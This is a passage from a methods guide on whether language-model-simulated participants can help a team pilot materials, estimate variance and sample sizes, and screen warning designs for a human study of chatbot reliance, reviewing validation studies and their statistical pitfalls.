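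If simulated participants reveal no problems, the team still needs to test the materials with people. Kuric and colleagues doubt that models can judge whether people will understand a question, and NORC, a US research organisation, argues that simulated answers lack the messiness needed to test questions before a survey goes out. Both objections count more against a simulation that finds no problems than against one that finds some, because the team can check the problems it finds. The team should not rely on simulated participants to establish that people will notice a warning, finish the quiz or find it hard enough. Nor should it drop a warning design because simulated participants overlooked it, since that would screen out the design rather than repair it.

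A small human pilot covers much of this gap. If a fault affects a proportion p of people, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A pilot of 20 people at $10 each would therefore give the team an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects one person in ten. The participants should take the quiz on the real page and then say whether they saw a warning. If eight of them missed a warning that every simulated participant reported seeing, the team should change the warning's size or position before comparing the wording of 20 designs.

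## Estimating variance and choosing the sample size

Once the materials work, the team has to decide how many people to recruit for each condition. A warning that works will probably look ineffective if the team recruits too few people, while recruiting too many wastes money that could have tested another design. The calculation depends on results that nobody has collected yet, so a simulated pilot is tempting. An article from Stanford University (2025) lists estimating optimal sample sizes among the uses of simulated participants. Some political scientists have proposed running the whole pilot on simulated participants built from representative survey data, and using it to estimate both the sample size and the power.

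### The formula and its two inputs

Suppose the team compares one warning design with the control and puts n people in each condition. Let σ be the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers each person submits, and Δ the true difference in the average number between the two conditions. The observed difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is how much it typically differs from Δ by chance.

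At the usual 5% threshold, a result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of studies, the observed difference will be larger than Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly on the threshold, so Δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

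The last step works because d is Δ divided by σ. For d = 0.2, the formula gives about 393 people per arm, which is why the team planned for roughly 400.

Those 393 are usable records. If the team had to discard as large a share as Zhan and colleagues did, it would need to recruit 470 per arm. Simulated participants rarely fail an attention check, so the team has to take the discard rate from human studies. The formula covers only one comparison. If the team tests five designs against the control and divides the 5% threshold equally among the five comparisons, it needs about 584 usable records per arm.

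The effect size d is a raw difference divided by a standard deviation, and a simulator can get either one wrong. If the simulated difference is k times the true one and the simulated standard deviation is r times the true one, the planned sample size will be 393 × (r/k)² people per arm. The study's true power will be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 2.8 × (r/k) − 1.96.

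Simulated effects are often larger than human ones. If the simulator doubles the effect of a warning, from half a wrong answer to a whole one, d rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the team would plan for only 98 people per arm. The human study of five designs and a control would then cost under $6,000 instead of about $24,000, but its true power would be about 29%, so the team would miss a working warning about seven times in ten. With 98 people per arm, the observed effect has to reach d = 0.28 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by at least 40%.

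An error in the standard deviation is harder to notice, since the predicted difference may look reasonable. If the simulator gets the difference right but produces a standard deviation of 1.75 wrong answers instead of 2.5 (70% of the human figure), the planned sample is about 193 people per arm and true power is about 50%. If both errors occur, the planned sample is 48 people per arm and the study has about a one in six chance of detecting the effect.

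Underestimating the effect wastes money. If the simulated effect is half the real one, the team would plan to recruit about 1,570 people per arm. If the simulator shows no effect, no sample is large enough, and a team that trusted the calculation would drop the design without testing it.

The team ran the same 200 personas through every condition, so its software might calculate an effect size from each persona's change between conditions. If the personas' answers in two conditions correlate at 0.9, this paired effect size is more than twice the ordinary d. The human study puts different people in each condition, so the team has to base its effect size on the spread between people instead.

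### How much simulated answers vary

In the extreme case, simulated answers don't vary at all. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 psychology studies about 1,000 times each on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with no personas and the default temperature of 1. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, so the planned analysis was impossible. Of 1,030 runs, 99.6% chose the most conservative political identity available. Every run preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered questions of taste and opinion as if they had a right answer.

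Their results also show that too little variation inflates d. In one study, participants judge how generous a gift is, and an expensive item from a cheap category seems more generous than a cheap item from an expensive one. The effect was d = 0.78 in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on people, and d = 9.25 in GPT-3.5. Two averages can't differ by more than the length of the rating scale, so the simulated standard deviation was at most about 11% of that length. With d = 9.25, the sample-size formula gives less than one person per arm.

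Personas restore some of the variation. Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* also simulated the Many Labs 2 studies, using personas that included personality traits as well as demographics. The average variance of the answers was 2.4 times as large as without personas, which makes the standard deviation about 1.5 times as large. This compares two simulations, so it doesn't show how close either came to the variance of people's answers. If the simulated answers hardly varied without personas, 2.4 times that variance could still be far too little.

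In the Pew study of September 2026, Smith reports that simulated respondents still made some answers look nearly universal. Hullman and colleagues cite six earlier comparisons that found less variance in simulated answers than in human ones, and point out that the lower variance distorts standardised effect sizes and significance tests.

Two papers from 2026 measured the gap. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee compared the spread of simulated and human answers in four public datasets. For three datasets they used simulations that other researchers had released, and for the fourth they generated the answers with a released model. Suchecki and Florès compared their 14,000 simulated Europeans with the real respondents they were modeled on. They report variance ratios of 0.872 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.615 for GPT-5 mini, and the table gives the square roots. The table's last two columns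 apply each ratio to the warning study, assuming the simulator gets the raw difference right.

| Answers simulated | Model | Simulated SD as a share of human SD | People per arm in the plan | True power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 questions from studies of digital twins | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 156 | 42% |
| 49 questions from the survey used to build those twins | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.58 | 132 | 37% |
| 556 outcomes from 40 social science studies | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on other studies | 0.49 | 94 | 28% |
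| 4 US political attitude questions | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 385 | 79% |
| 15 European attitude questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 343 | 74% |
| The same 15 questions | GPT-5 mini | 0.78 | 242 | 59% |

The ratios from Ahn and colleagues are medians, so some questions did worse. Temperature explains part of the gap in at least two rows, since GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned Qwen model both ran at zero. It can't explain all of it, because Gemini also ran at zero and came close to the human spread. The subject of the questions may matter more, since the three highest ratios come from social and political attitudes, which models can infer from a persona more easily than responses to a new task. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a team using a newer one should measure its ratio rather than use one from the table.

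### Why a good predictor can have too little spread

People's answers vary both between backgrounds and among people with the same background. A simulator that gave the average human answer for each persona would reproduce only the first kind of variation. In Suchecki and Florès' data, the persona explained 19% of the variance in human answers, so the standard deviation of such a simulator's answers would be √0.19, or 44%, of the human one. The simulator would be an excellent predictor by most measures, but a study planned from its standard deviation would have 23% power.

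*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) supports simulation on theoretical grounds but has the same limit. Yang proves that, under stated assumptions, a language model's error in predicting the average response to each condition shrinks to a fixed bias, and that without this bias the model predicts as well as any method could. The proof covers only averages and does not show that the model reproduces the distribution of answers. Yang also excludes safety-critical applications and new kinds of experiment with no counterpart in the training data, which rules out much of what a safety team would want to simulate.

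*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changing prompts to match individuals' answers more closely can worsen the match to the overall distribution. A team that chose its simulator for accuracy about individuals may therefore get a less accurate standard deviation from it.

Fine-tuning on human answers can widen the spread of simulated answers but make their averages less accurate. In the studies of digital twins, Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised its standard deviation from 63% to 93% of the human value, but also raised its average error in predicting the mean answer to a question from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. These are errors in average answers rather than in treatment effects, but a team that needs both a difference and a standard deviation cannot assume that improving one estimate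 leaves the other unchanged.

Even when the total variance of simulated responses is realistic, its components may not be. As a share of total human variance, the variance left after accounting for the persona was 81% in people but only 14.7% in GPT-5 mini. This matters if the team plans to adjust its results for participants' characteristics, a common way to reduce noise and recruit fewer participants. In people, adjusting for everything in those personas would reduce the required sample by about a fifth, from 393 per arm to 318. A team relying on GPT-5 mini's figures would recruit only 58 per arm, giving the adjusted study about 22% power.

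Persuasion studies have a similar problem, because they usually measure belief before and after the conversation. If the two measurements correlate at ρ, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in simulated participants, who have their earlier answer in the prompt, and 0.6 in people. A sample size calculated from the simulation would be 141 people per arm, when the study would need about 250.

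### Yes-or-no outcomes, counts and groups

Some safety outcomes have only two values, such as whether a participant reveals a health condition. The variance then follows from the base rate, the proportion p who do so, and equals p(1 − p). The team no longer needs a separate standard deviation, and the sample size becomes:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For example, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) needed 796 observations per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57% at 80% power, though its observations were chatbots' replies rather than people. The formula above gives 794 because it calculates the variance slightly differently.

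The base rate may itself be wrong, and correcting it can take a lot of human data. In the behavioural trials in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), it took fine-tuning on a pilot from the trial itself to bring the simulated rates within sampling error of the real ones. The consequences of a wrong base rate depend on whether the team states the expected effect in percentage points or as a proportion of that rate. Suppose 50% of people would reveal a health condition to a chatbot and a warning would reduce this to 45%, which takes about 1,560 people per arm to detect. If the simulated base rate is 10% and the team still expects a drop of 5 percentage points, it will recruit 432 people per arm and have 31% power. If it instead expects the warning to cut disclosure by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, it will plan for about 13,500 people per arm and probably abandon the study.

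Counts are even harder, because a few people with very high numbers can account for much of the variance. *Beyond Averages* (2026) simulated an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Korean consumers chose instant noodles under 12 different promotions. The models reproduced the pattern of preferences across promotions reasonably well but missed the variability in how many packets people bought, including the extreme values. The number of personal details someone tells a chatbot is a similar outcome. If the simulator leaves out the few people who disclose the most, it will underestimate the variance, and a sample size based on that estimate will be too small.

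Sometimes researchers have to assign whole groups, such as school classes or villages, to a condition. People in the same group tend to answer alike, so each additional person adds less information. The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures this similarity as the share of the variance that lies between groups. With m people in each group, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For classes of 25 pupils and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 2.2, which raises the required sample from 393 pupils per arm to 865, or about 35 classes. A study that ignored the grouping and recruited only 393 pupils per arm would have 47% power.

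A simulator is a poor source for the intraclass correlation. Simulated pupils who answer in separate requests share no teacher and never talk to one another, so their correlation will be close to zero. The team could describe the class or village in each persona, but models often exaggerate the effect of persona details, which could make the correlation too high.

The same problem arises when a study averages several ratings from each participant. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, planned for a correlation of 0.20 between one person's ratings, well above the estimate from its human pilot. This was a cautious choice because the more correlated the ratings are, the less information each one adds.

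### Human pilots, published figures and a chosen minimum

A small human pilot can't supply the effect size. Suppose the team pilots one warning on 20 people and the control on another 20. If the true effect is d = 0.2, the pilot's estimate has a standard error of about 0.32. In roughly one pilot in four, the warning will appear useless or harmful. In another one in four, the estimate will be at least 0.4, and a main study sized from it will have 29% power or less. If the team goes ahead only when the pilot shows an effect of at least 0.2, the estimates from those pilots will average 0.45, more than twice the true effect.

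Hullman and colleagues describe the noise in small pilots as one reason to consider simulation, since a model can produce any number of responses cheaply. Simulating more participants reduces this noise but not the simulator's bias. With 2,000 simulated participants per arm, the team would estimate the simulator's effect very precisely, but that effect may be twice the effect in humans.

A pilot is much better at estimating the standard deviation. If answers are roughly normally distributed, the pooled estimate from the same 40 people will fall within about 22% of the true figure 95% of the time. Three of the six simulated ratios in the table lie outside that range. At $10 per person, the pilot would cost $400 and give the team a better estimate than half of those simulations did. Its only errors would come from chance and any difference between pilot participants and those in the main study.

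Some researchers already estimate variance from a pilot but choose the effect size themselves. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested how the detail and confidence of a chatbot's answers influence what people believe. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a pilot of 57 people and kept its estimates of how much participants varied, but replaced the pilot's effects with target values. They then generated artificial datasets of 100 to 500 participants. Power passed 80% at 300 participants, and the final sample had 304.

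*A Cracked Mirror* also used a cautious estimate of the standard deviation. Its pilot recruited 58 people, covered one language model and left out the conversation topics planned for the main study. The statistical model gave a standard deviation of at most 1.45, but the researchers planned with the larger observed value of 2.05 because adding models and topics was likely to increase the variation. Other things being equal, using the larger value doubles the required sample size.

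Published studies are often the easiest source of a standard deviation. If a paper reports only a raw difference and the standardized difference d, the standard deviation is the raw difference divided by d. The published study should match the planned one in outcome, scale and kind of participants, because a study that recruited only experienced chatbot users may have less spread than one open to everybody. Published effect sizes are less useful, because small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the effect.

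The target effect should be the smallest one that matters in practice, such as the team's minimum of half a wrong answer per person. That threshold doesn't depend on any pilot, human or simulated. It is better to set it in wrong answers than as d = 0.2, because the number of wrong answers d represents changes with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation turns out to be 3.5 instead of 2.5, d = 0.2 corresponds to 0.7 wrong answers, and a study with 393 people per arm will often miss a warning that prevents half a wrong answer per person.

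Many studies instead assume a conventional "medium" effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which tested whether talking to a language model shifts people's values, made this assumption and had 50 people in each of four conditions. At that size, a two-arm comparison has 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.56 or more. The paper reports the smallest effect it could have detected beside each null result, so readers can see what the study might have missed. Doing the same would help any team limited to a small sample.

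### What the simulator can contribute

If no comparable human figure exists, the team can use a simulator to get a provisional standard deviation, provided they correct it and replace it with an estimate from human data as soon as people have taken part. They should not use a simulator to estimate the effect size.

The correction requires a past study with a similar outcome and published human data. The team simulates that study, divides the simulated standard deviation by the human one, and then divides the new study's simulated standard deviation by that ratio. Without such a study, if the true ratio could be anywhere in the table's range, a simulated standard deviation of 1.75 wrong answers could correspond to a human one anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6. To detect a difference of half a wrong answer, the team would need about 200 people per arm if the human standard deviation is 1.8 and about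 800 if it is 3.6.

The team could also ask the model to estimate the distribution of answers directly, such as the percentage of people who would submit no wrong answers, one, two and so on, instead of generating answers one by one. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe the distribution of a group's answers better than they simulate it. This would take only a few requests, and if the two methods disagreed widely, the team would have reason not to trust either. Agreement would be less informative, because both estimates come from the same model.

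Hullman and colleagues suggest another use, in which researchers tell the model what scale and variance they expect and have it generate datasets that fit or challenge those expectations. The researchers can then check whether their analysis still works if, say, most people score zero. Ordinary statistical software can do the same, but a language model is easier to use for people who don't program. The researchers supply the variance themselves, so the model can't misestimate it.

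The team can check its initial estimate of the standard deviation early in the main study. After the first 100 people, it calculates one standard deviation across all participants, without comparing the conditions, and updates the sample size. Combining the conditions barely changes the result, because a difference of half a wrong answer between two equal groups adds only 1% to a variance of 6.25. The team should write the rule and a maximum sample size into its plan beforehand, so that the ethics board can approve the number of people exposed and nobody can extend the study just because the results look promising.

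## How well simulated treatment effects predict human ones

A simulator that gets the size of every effect wrong can still be useful for screening if it puts the conditions in roughly the right order. If the simulator doubled the effect of each warning design, the team would plan too small a study but would still choose the five best designs to test with people. Researchers have tested how closely simulated effects follow human ones by simulating experiments for which they already had human results.

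Researchers don't agree on how to score simulated treatment effects against human ones. Hullman and colleagues found little consensus on what it takes to show that simulated participants are valid for studying human behaviour. Some researchers count how often the direction or statistical significance of an effect matches, while others calculate a correlation or measure the errors. The same predictions can do well on one score and badly on another.

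### Seventy survey experiments

The most prominent test is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, all from nationally representative US samples. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, which matters because journals favour striking results, so an archive of ordinary published studies would contain many overestimated effects.

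Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that people in one condition had read, and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for a representative range of people in each condition. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions. They compared the predicted effects with those measured in human participants.

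Simulated and human treatment effects were strongly correlated. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed the predictions released with the *Nature* paper and reported a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

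GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are a fairly demanding standard because averaging many guesses partly cancels individual errors. Combining the two gave better results than either alone, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. A team with 20 warning designs could therefore ask colleagues, as well as the model, to rank them, which takes little effort.

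The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Bickley concludes that the model can indicate which of two messages will probably work better, but not whether the difference will be tiny or large. Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, with some differences favouring white and Republican samples.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also used their data to assess three practical applications: pilot testing, choosing interventions, and identifying published effects that need replication. They surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. They also tested one form of misuse by asking GPT-4 to identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. A safety team would want the same ability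 when choosing which harmful messages to study.

### Significant results where people showed none

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, asked GPT-4 to play the participants rather than forecast how groups of people would respond. They randomly selected 50 suitable articles from five psychology and management journals, which gave them 154 experiments with 53,840 human participants. All the experiments presented a scenario and asked for a judgement or a choice. Cui and colleagues excluded any that relied on personal experience, physical measurements, observed behaviour or group interaction. They simulated one and a half times as many participants as each original experiment had.

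Of 417 main effects that were significant in people and had a clear direction, GPT-4 reproduced 317 (76%), meaning that its result was also significant and in the same direction. A main effect is the overall difference that a treatment makes. GPT-4 reproduced only 39 of 83 interactions (47%), which are differences that depend on something else, as when a warning helps novices but not experts. Success was less likely when the topic was ethics, moral judgement or race, which Cui and colleagues attribute to training that makes models cautious about controversial answers. The success rate was also lower when they had to adapt the materials, for instance by describing a picture in words (69%, compared with 80% for unaltered experiments).

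The 100 main effects that GPT-4 failed to reproduce are the results most like false negatives in a screen. Having too few simulated participants can't explain these failures, because average power was nearly 99%. Some of the original findings may have been flukes that would not replicate in a new human sample either, so GPT-4 could have missed less than 24% of the real effects.

GPT-4 also produced significant effects in 71.6% of cases where the original study had found none. This would be a serious problem for a team that kept every warning with a significant simulated effect. If 4 of its 20 warnings worked and the simulator had the same error rates as in these experiments, the team would keep about 3 of the 4 working warnings and 11 or 12 of the other 16. The proportion of working warnings would rise only from 20% to 21%.

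The team would do somewhat better by keeping only designs with significant effects in the helpful direction. If the spurious effects were equally likely to go either way, it would keep about 6 of the useless designs, and 35% of the designs it kept would work. But the split may be uneven, since a model that recognises a warning's purpose could be more likely to produce an effect in the expected direction. Some treatments with null results in humans may also have real effects that the original study was too small to detect.

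Statistical significance is a poor rule for screening designs because it depends on the number of simulated participants, which the team can raise at will, and on the spread of their answers, which is usually too small. Ranking the designs by the size of their simulated effects avoids the first problem, and also avoids the second if the team compares raw differences on the same outcome.

The simulated effects, measured as correlations, were on average 1.43 times as large as the originals, but there were errors in both directions. Only 19% of the simulated confidence intervals contained the original effect. Another 51.5% lay entirely above it, so the remaining 29% or so must have lain entirely below it, meaning the simulated effect was too small or had the wrong sign. Dividing every simulated effect by 1.43 would move the ones that were already too small further from the human result.

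### A reference that always predicts no effect

Shao and colleagues checked how much of GPT-4's success in the 70 experiments a much simpler predictor could match. This predictor, which they call the zero reference, predicts an effect of zero for every treatment.

They scored both predictors with an equivalence test, which asks whether two effects are close enough to count as the same. The researcher first chooses a margin, here 0.20 standard deviations. A prediction passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between it and the human effect lies entirely within that margin. For the zero reference, the difference is just the human effect, b, with its standard error, SE, so it passes when:

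|b| + 1.645 × SE < 0.20

Suppose a human study with 400 people per condition finds that a warning has an effect of d = 0.05. The standard error is about 0.07, so the left side is 0.17 and the zero reference passes. A simulator that predicted 0.10 very precisely would get the same score and also pass, because it is also off by 0.05. The team could say the simulator matched the human result, but the zero reference matched it equally well without using any information about the warning. If the human effect were 0.20, the left side for the zero reference would be 0.32 and it would fail.

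GPT-4 passed 58 of the 156 comparisons, and the zero reference passed 72. The zero reference also passed 42 (72%) of the comparisons that GPT-4 passed. A simulator with GPT-4's level of random noise and no response to the treatment would have passed about 61. The number of passes therefore provides no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments.

The evidence that GPT-4 responds to treatment comes from the 84 comparisons that the zero reference failed. GPT-4 passed 16 of them, while an unresponsive simulator with the same noise would have passed fewer than two. The zero reference also passed 72% of the comparisons that GPT-4 passed. That figure should be compared with 50% rather than zero, because a simulator that reproduced every human estimate, apart from that noise, would have shared about half of its passes with the zero reference.

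Shao and colleagues also found that GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% smaller than that of always predicting zero. They then multiplied its predictions for each study by a single factor estimated from the other studies in the archive. This raised the reduction to 66% and the number of passes to 76, of which 54 were still shared with the zero reference.

GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects but reduced error by only 10%, because they were about twice as large as the human effects. A simulator that always predicts exactly twice the human effect has a perfect correlation with the human results. Yet it predicts 0.4 when the true effect is 0.2, which is as far off as predicting zero. Halving its predictions would remove all the error. GPT-4's predictions were also noisy, so rescaling them removed only part of their error. The 66% reduction after rescaling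 is about what a correlation of 0.81 allows, since 0.81 squared is 0.66.

These results can be read as favourable to screening. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number does not change their order, so a screen that keeps the top five designs would keep the same five before and after rescaling. The correlation and the 66% are therefore the relevant figures for screening, and the unscaled errors hardly matter. The zero reference would be useless as a screen despite its 72 passes, because it gives all 20 designs the same score.

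Claims that a simulator has been validated deserve scepticism. Before rescaling, GPT-4's estimates were barely more accurate than predicting no effect for every treatment, and most of its apparent matches came from comparisons where people had shown little or no effect. A team that reads that a simulator "matched human results in most experiments" should check how often a prediction of zero would have matched them too. Rescaling requires human results from similar studies, and a scaling factor estimated from US survey experiments may not suit a study of reliance on chatbots.

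The two readings are compatible, and the favourable one matters more for a screen that only ranks designs. It is not conclusive, because both the correlation and the reduction in error describe effects from many different studies. The reanalysis is also exploratory, because Shao and colleagues chose the margin of 0.20 for this archive after the human results were public, although shared passes exceeded the 50% benchmark for margins from 0.15 to 0.30.

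### Many studies compared with one study

A correlation across studies can be high even if the simulator ranks the conditions within each study badly. Suppose three warnings in one study reduce reliance by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 standard deviations, and three persuasive messages in another change opinions by 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. A simulator that reversed the order within each study would predict 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for the warnings and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 for the messages. The correlation between predicted and actual effects would still be 0.92 across all six conditions. The simulator would correctly predict that the messages have larger effects than the warnings, but a team that used it to choose a warning would pick the least effective one.

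The archive of 70 experiments consists largely of comparisons between studies. The 156 hypothesised comparisons came from 51 experiments, about three from each, and the experiments differed in topic, treatment and outcome. Ranking 20 versions of a warning is harder because their effects are much closer together.

The size of this problem depends on how much the effects vary. Suppose the simulator's random errors give a correlation of 0.81 across the archive. If the effects within one study vary a third as much as those across the archive, errors of the same size lower the correlation to about 0.42. The real correlation could be higher, since an error that affects every condition in a study equally, such as overestimating how much people trust chatbots, doesn't change the order of the conditions.

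Megastudies provide a closer test. A megastudy compares many treatments in one large experiment, usually with the same control and outcomes. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 of them with 606 effects, about 40 per study. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Expert judgement is the right comparison because, without a simulator, somebody would still have to choose five of the 20 designs. The megastudies give no reason to think a simulator would choose better than a group of experts, but it can rank hundreds of designs in an afternoon.

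Noise in the human results accounts for some of the drop. With 400 people per condition, the measured effects of equally good designs vary by about 0.05 standard deviations by chance. If the true effects also vary by 0.05, even perfect predictions of them would correlate at only about 0.71 with the measured effects. A fair score for a simulator would take this limit into account.

Predictions within a single study can be very accurate. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous OpenAI model. The models forecast the results directly rather than simulating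 participants' answers, and the experiment covered several subjects, so its effects may have been easier to tell apart than the effects of 20 similar warnings. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is a good reason to test the particular model that will run the screen.

### Group decisions and field experiments

In most of these experiments, people read something and answered alone. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated groups respond to treatments as human groups do. They used three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. One described the possible responses to an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In another, the number of deaths in a military incident varied, and participants judged whether the incident was deliberate. The third attributed the same proposal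 to different authors. The human data came from 760 individuals, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which members advised a leader.

Zhu and colleagues simulated each participant with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and a persona drawn from the original survey. Members of a simulated group read the same chat history, decided in each round whether to contribute, and gave a private answer at the end. The group's decision was the median answer in groups of equals and the leader's answer in hierarchical groups.

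For individuals, the simulation matched the human results in all three experiments, showing an effect in two and none in the third. Without personas, it wrongly showed an effect in the third. For groups, the simulated effect matched the human one in direction in five of six comparisons, and in both direction and significance in four. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

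One of the mismatches would have been a false negative in a screen. Human groups of equals were more inclined to see the military incident as deliberate when it caused more deaths, but simulated groups showed no significant effect. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the simulated members focused on the phrase "without further information" in the scenario, agreed that they needed to know more, and gave the deaths less weight. The effect had appeared when the same model simulated participants answering alone, so a team that screened only the group version could have dropped a treatment that worked.

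The simulation did not identify who responded most strongly to a treatment. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of treatments and personal characteristics. The human and simulated results matched in 91, and in all of those neither showed a significant difference. Of the other 17 combinations, six showed a difference only in people and eleven only in the simulation. Always predicting "no difference" would have matched the human results in 102 combinations. These data don't support using simulation to screen for warnings that protect a vulnerable group, such as people with little experience of chatbots.

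Field experiments measure what people do in their ordinary lives, and there is less evidence on how well models predict their results. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a model chose the likely outcomes of published field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* puts the number of experiments at 319 and reports worse results for studies of gender and of non-Western countries. *The AI interviewer* puts the number at 276 and mentions complex social issues as a limit. The 78% figure is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If most published experiments reported that the treatment worked, always predicting success would also score well.

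### Results the model may have read

A model can also predict an experiment correctly because a report of it was in the training data. This is called leakage, and it makes a simulator look more accurate than it will be on new warnings, whose results don't exist yet.

To check whether GPT-4 was simply recalling results, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the cutoff date of its training data. The correlations between simulated and human treatment effects remained high, which is good evidence that it was not. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for specific details of several articles, which it consistently failed to give. This is a weaker check, because a model could have learned from an abstract or a news story that a treatment works without being able to recite the details.

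Even when a study's results are unpublished, the model may have read dozens of studies of the same idea, because new survey experiments often test well-known ideas in new words. Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success in predicting highly novel data. This is consistent with the high correlations for unpublished studies if most of those studies tested familiar ideas. The simulator could likewise predict results for some of the team's 20 designs better than others. A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes resembles many warnings in the research literature, so the simulator can draw on the results for those warnings. It has much less relevant evidence for an interactive design that nobody has tried.

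Leakage also makes it difficult to learn whether newer models predict treatment effects better. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Rerunning the 70 experiments on a current model may not give a fair comparison, because the human results and GPT-4's predictions are now public and may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. A clean test needs experiments run after the model was trained.

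Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 Anthropic model, on two climate change experiments. The first had 4,003 American participants and told the treatment group that 79% of Americans thought people should try to fight global warming. The second had 3,361 participants in 11 countries and gave the treatment group the equivalent figure for their own country. Shao and colleagues built a persona from each participant's answers before the treatment, then simulated that person with and without the message.

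When asked about the first experiment, Sonnet recognised it in all 20 attempts, but it never reproduced the 79% figure in the main recall test. It had therefore come across the study, but the test gave no evidence that it had memorised the figure.

Sonnet did not exaggerate the effects as GPT-4 had. The messages changed people's intention to speak up about climate change by 0.007 and 0.031 standard deviations, and the simulated changes were 0.028 and 0.040. An equivalence test ruled out an overestimate of more than 0.08. But always predicting zero would have passed this test in both experiments, and two open models passed it in the first experiment despite predicting a small effect in the wrong direction. Effects this close to zero can't show how well a simulator would predict the effect of a warning that works. Sonnet also greatly underestimated how much the first message changed people's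 beliefs about what others think.

A second test involved a larger human effect. Groups of five had to pool 30 facts spread among their members, with or without a chatbot to guide the discussion. In an experiment with 70 human groups per condition, groups with the chatbot mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without it. When Sonnet played all five members, the increase was 1.0, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance. Of two open models, Qwen produced an increase of 1.4 and Mistral a decrease of 1.8.

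Sonnet could not have matched the human result because its groups already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without help, which left room for an increase of only 2.8. The quiz has a similar problem, since simulated participants make no mistakes for a warning to prevent. A team that had learned from the 70 experiments to halve every simulated effect would have reduced Sonnet's estimate to 0.5 facts, less than a fifth of the effect in people.

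## Deciding which conditions get real participants

The team now has a simulated effect for each of its 20 warning designs but only enough money to test a few of them on people, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones.

Researchers were choosing among candidate designs long before they could simulate participants. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a study of text messages that encouraged Walmart Pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. The organisers asked roughly 100 behavioural scientists for proposals, received more than 30 designs and accepted nine, which together contained 22 versions of the messages. To choose them, the organisers merged similar ideas, checked feasibility with Walmart and judged each design's likely impact themselves. All 22 versions worked better than sending no message, but the rejected designs were never tested, and one of them might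 have beaten the best of the 22.

A simulator can replace or supplement the forecast of impact, but the team still has to check for overlap between conditions. If five of the team's 20 warnings are rewordings of one idea, they will probably get similar simulated effects and could take all five places in the study with real participants. The team should merge them before ranking the warnings.

### Four selection rules

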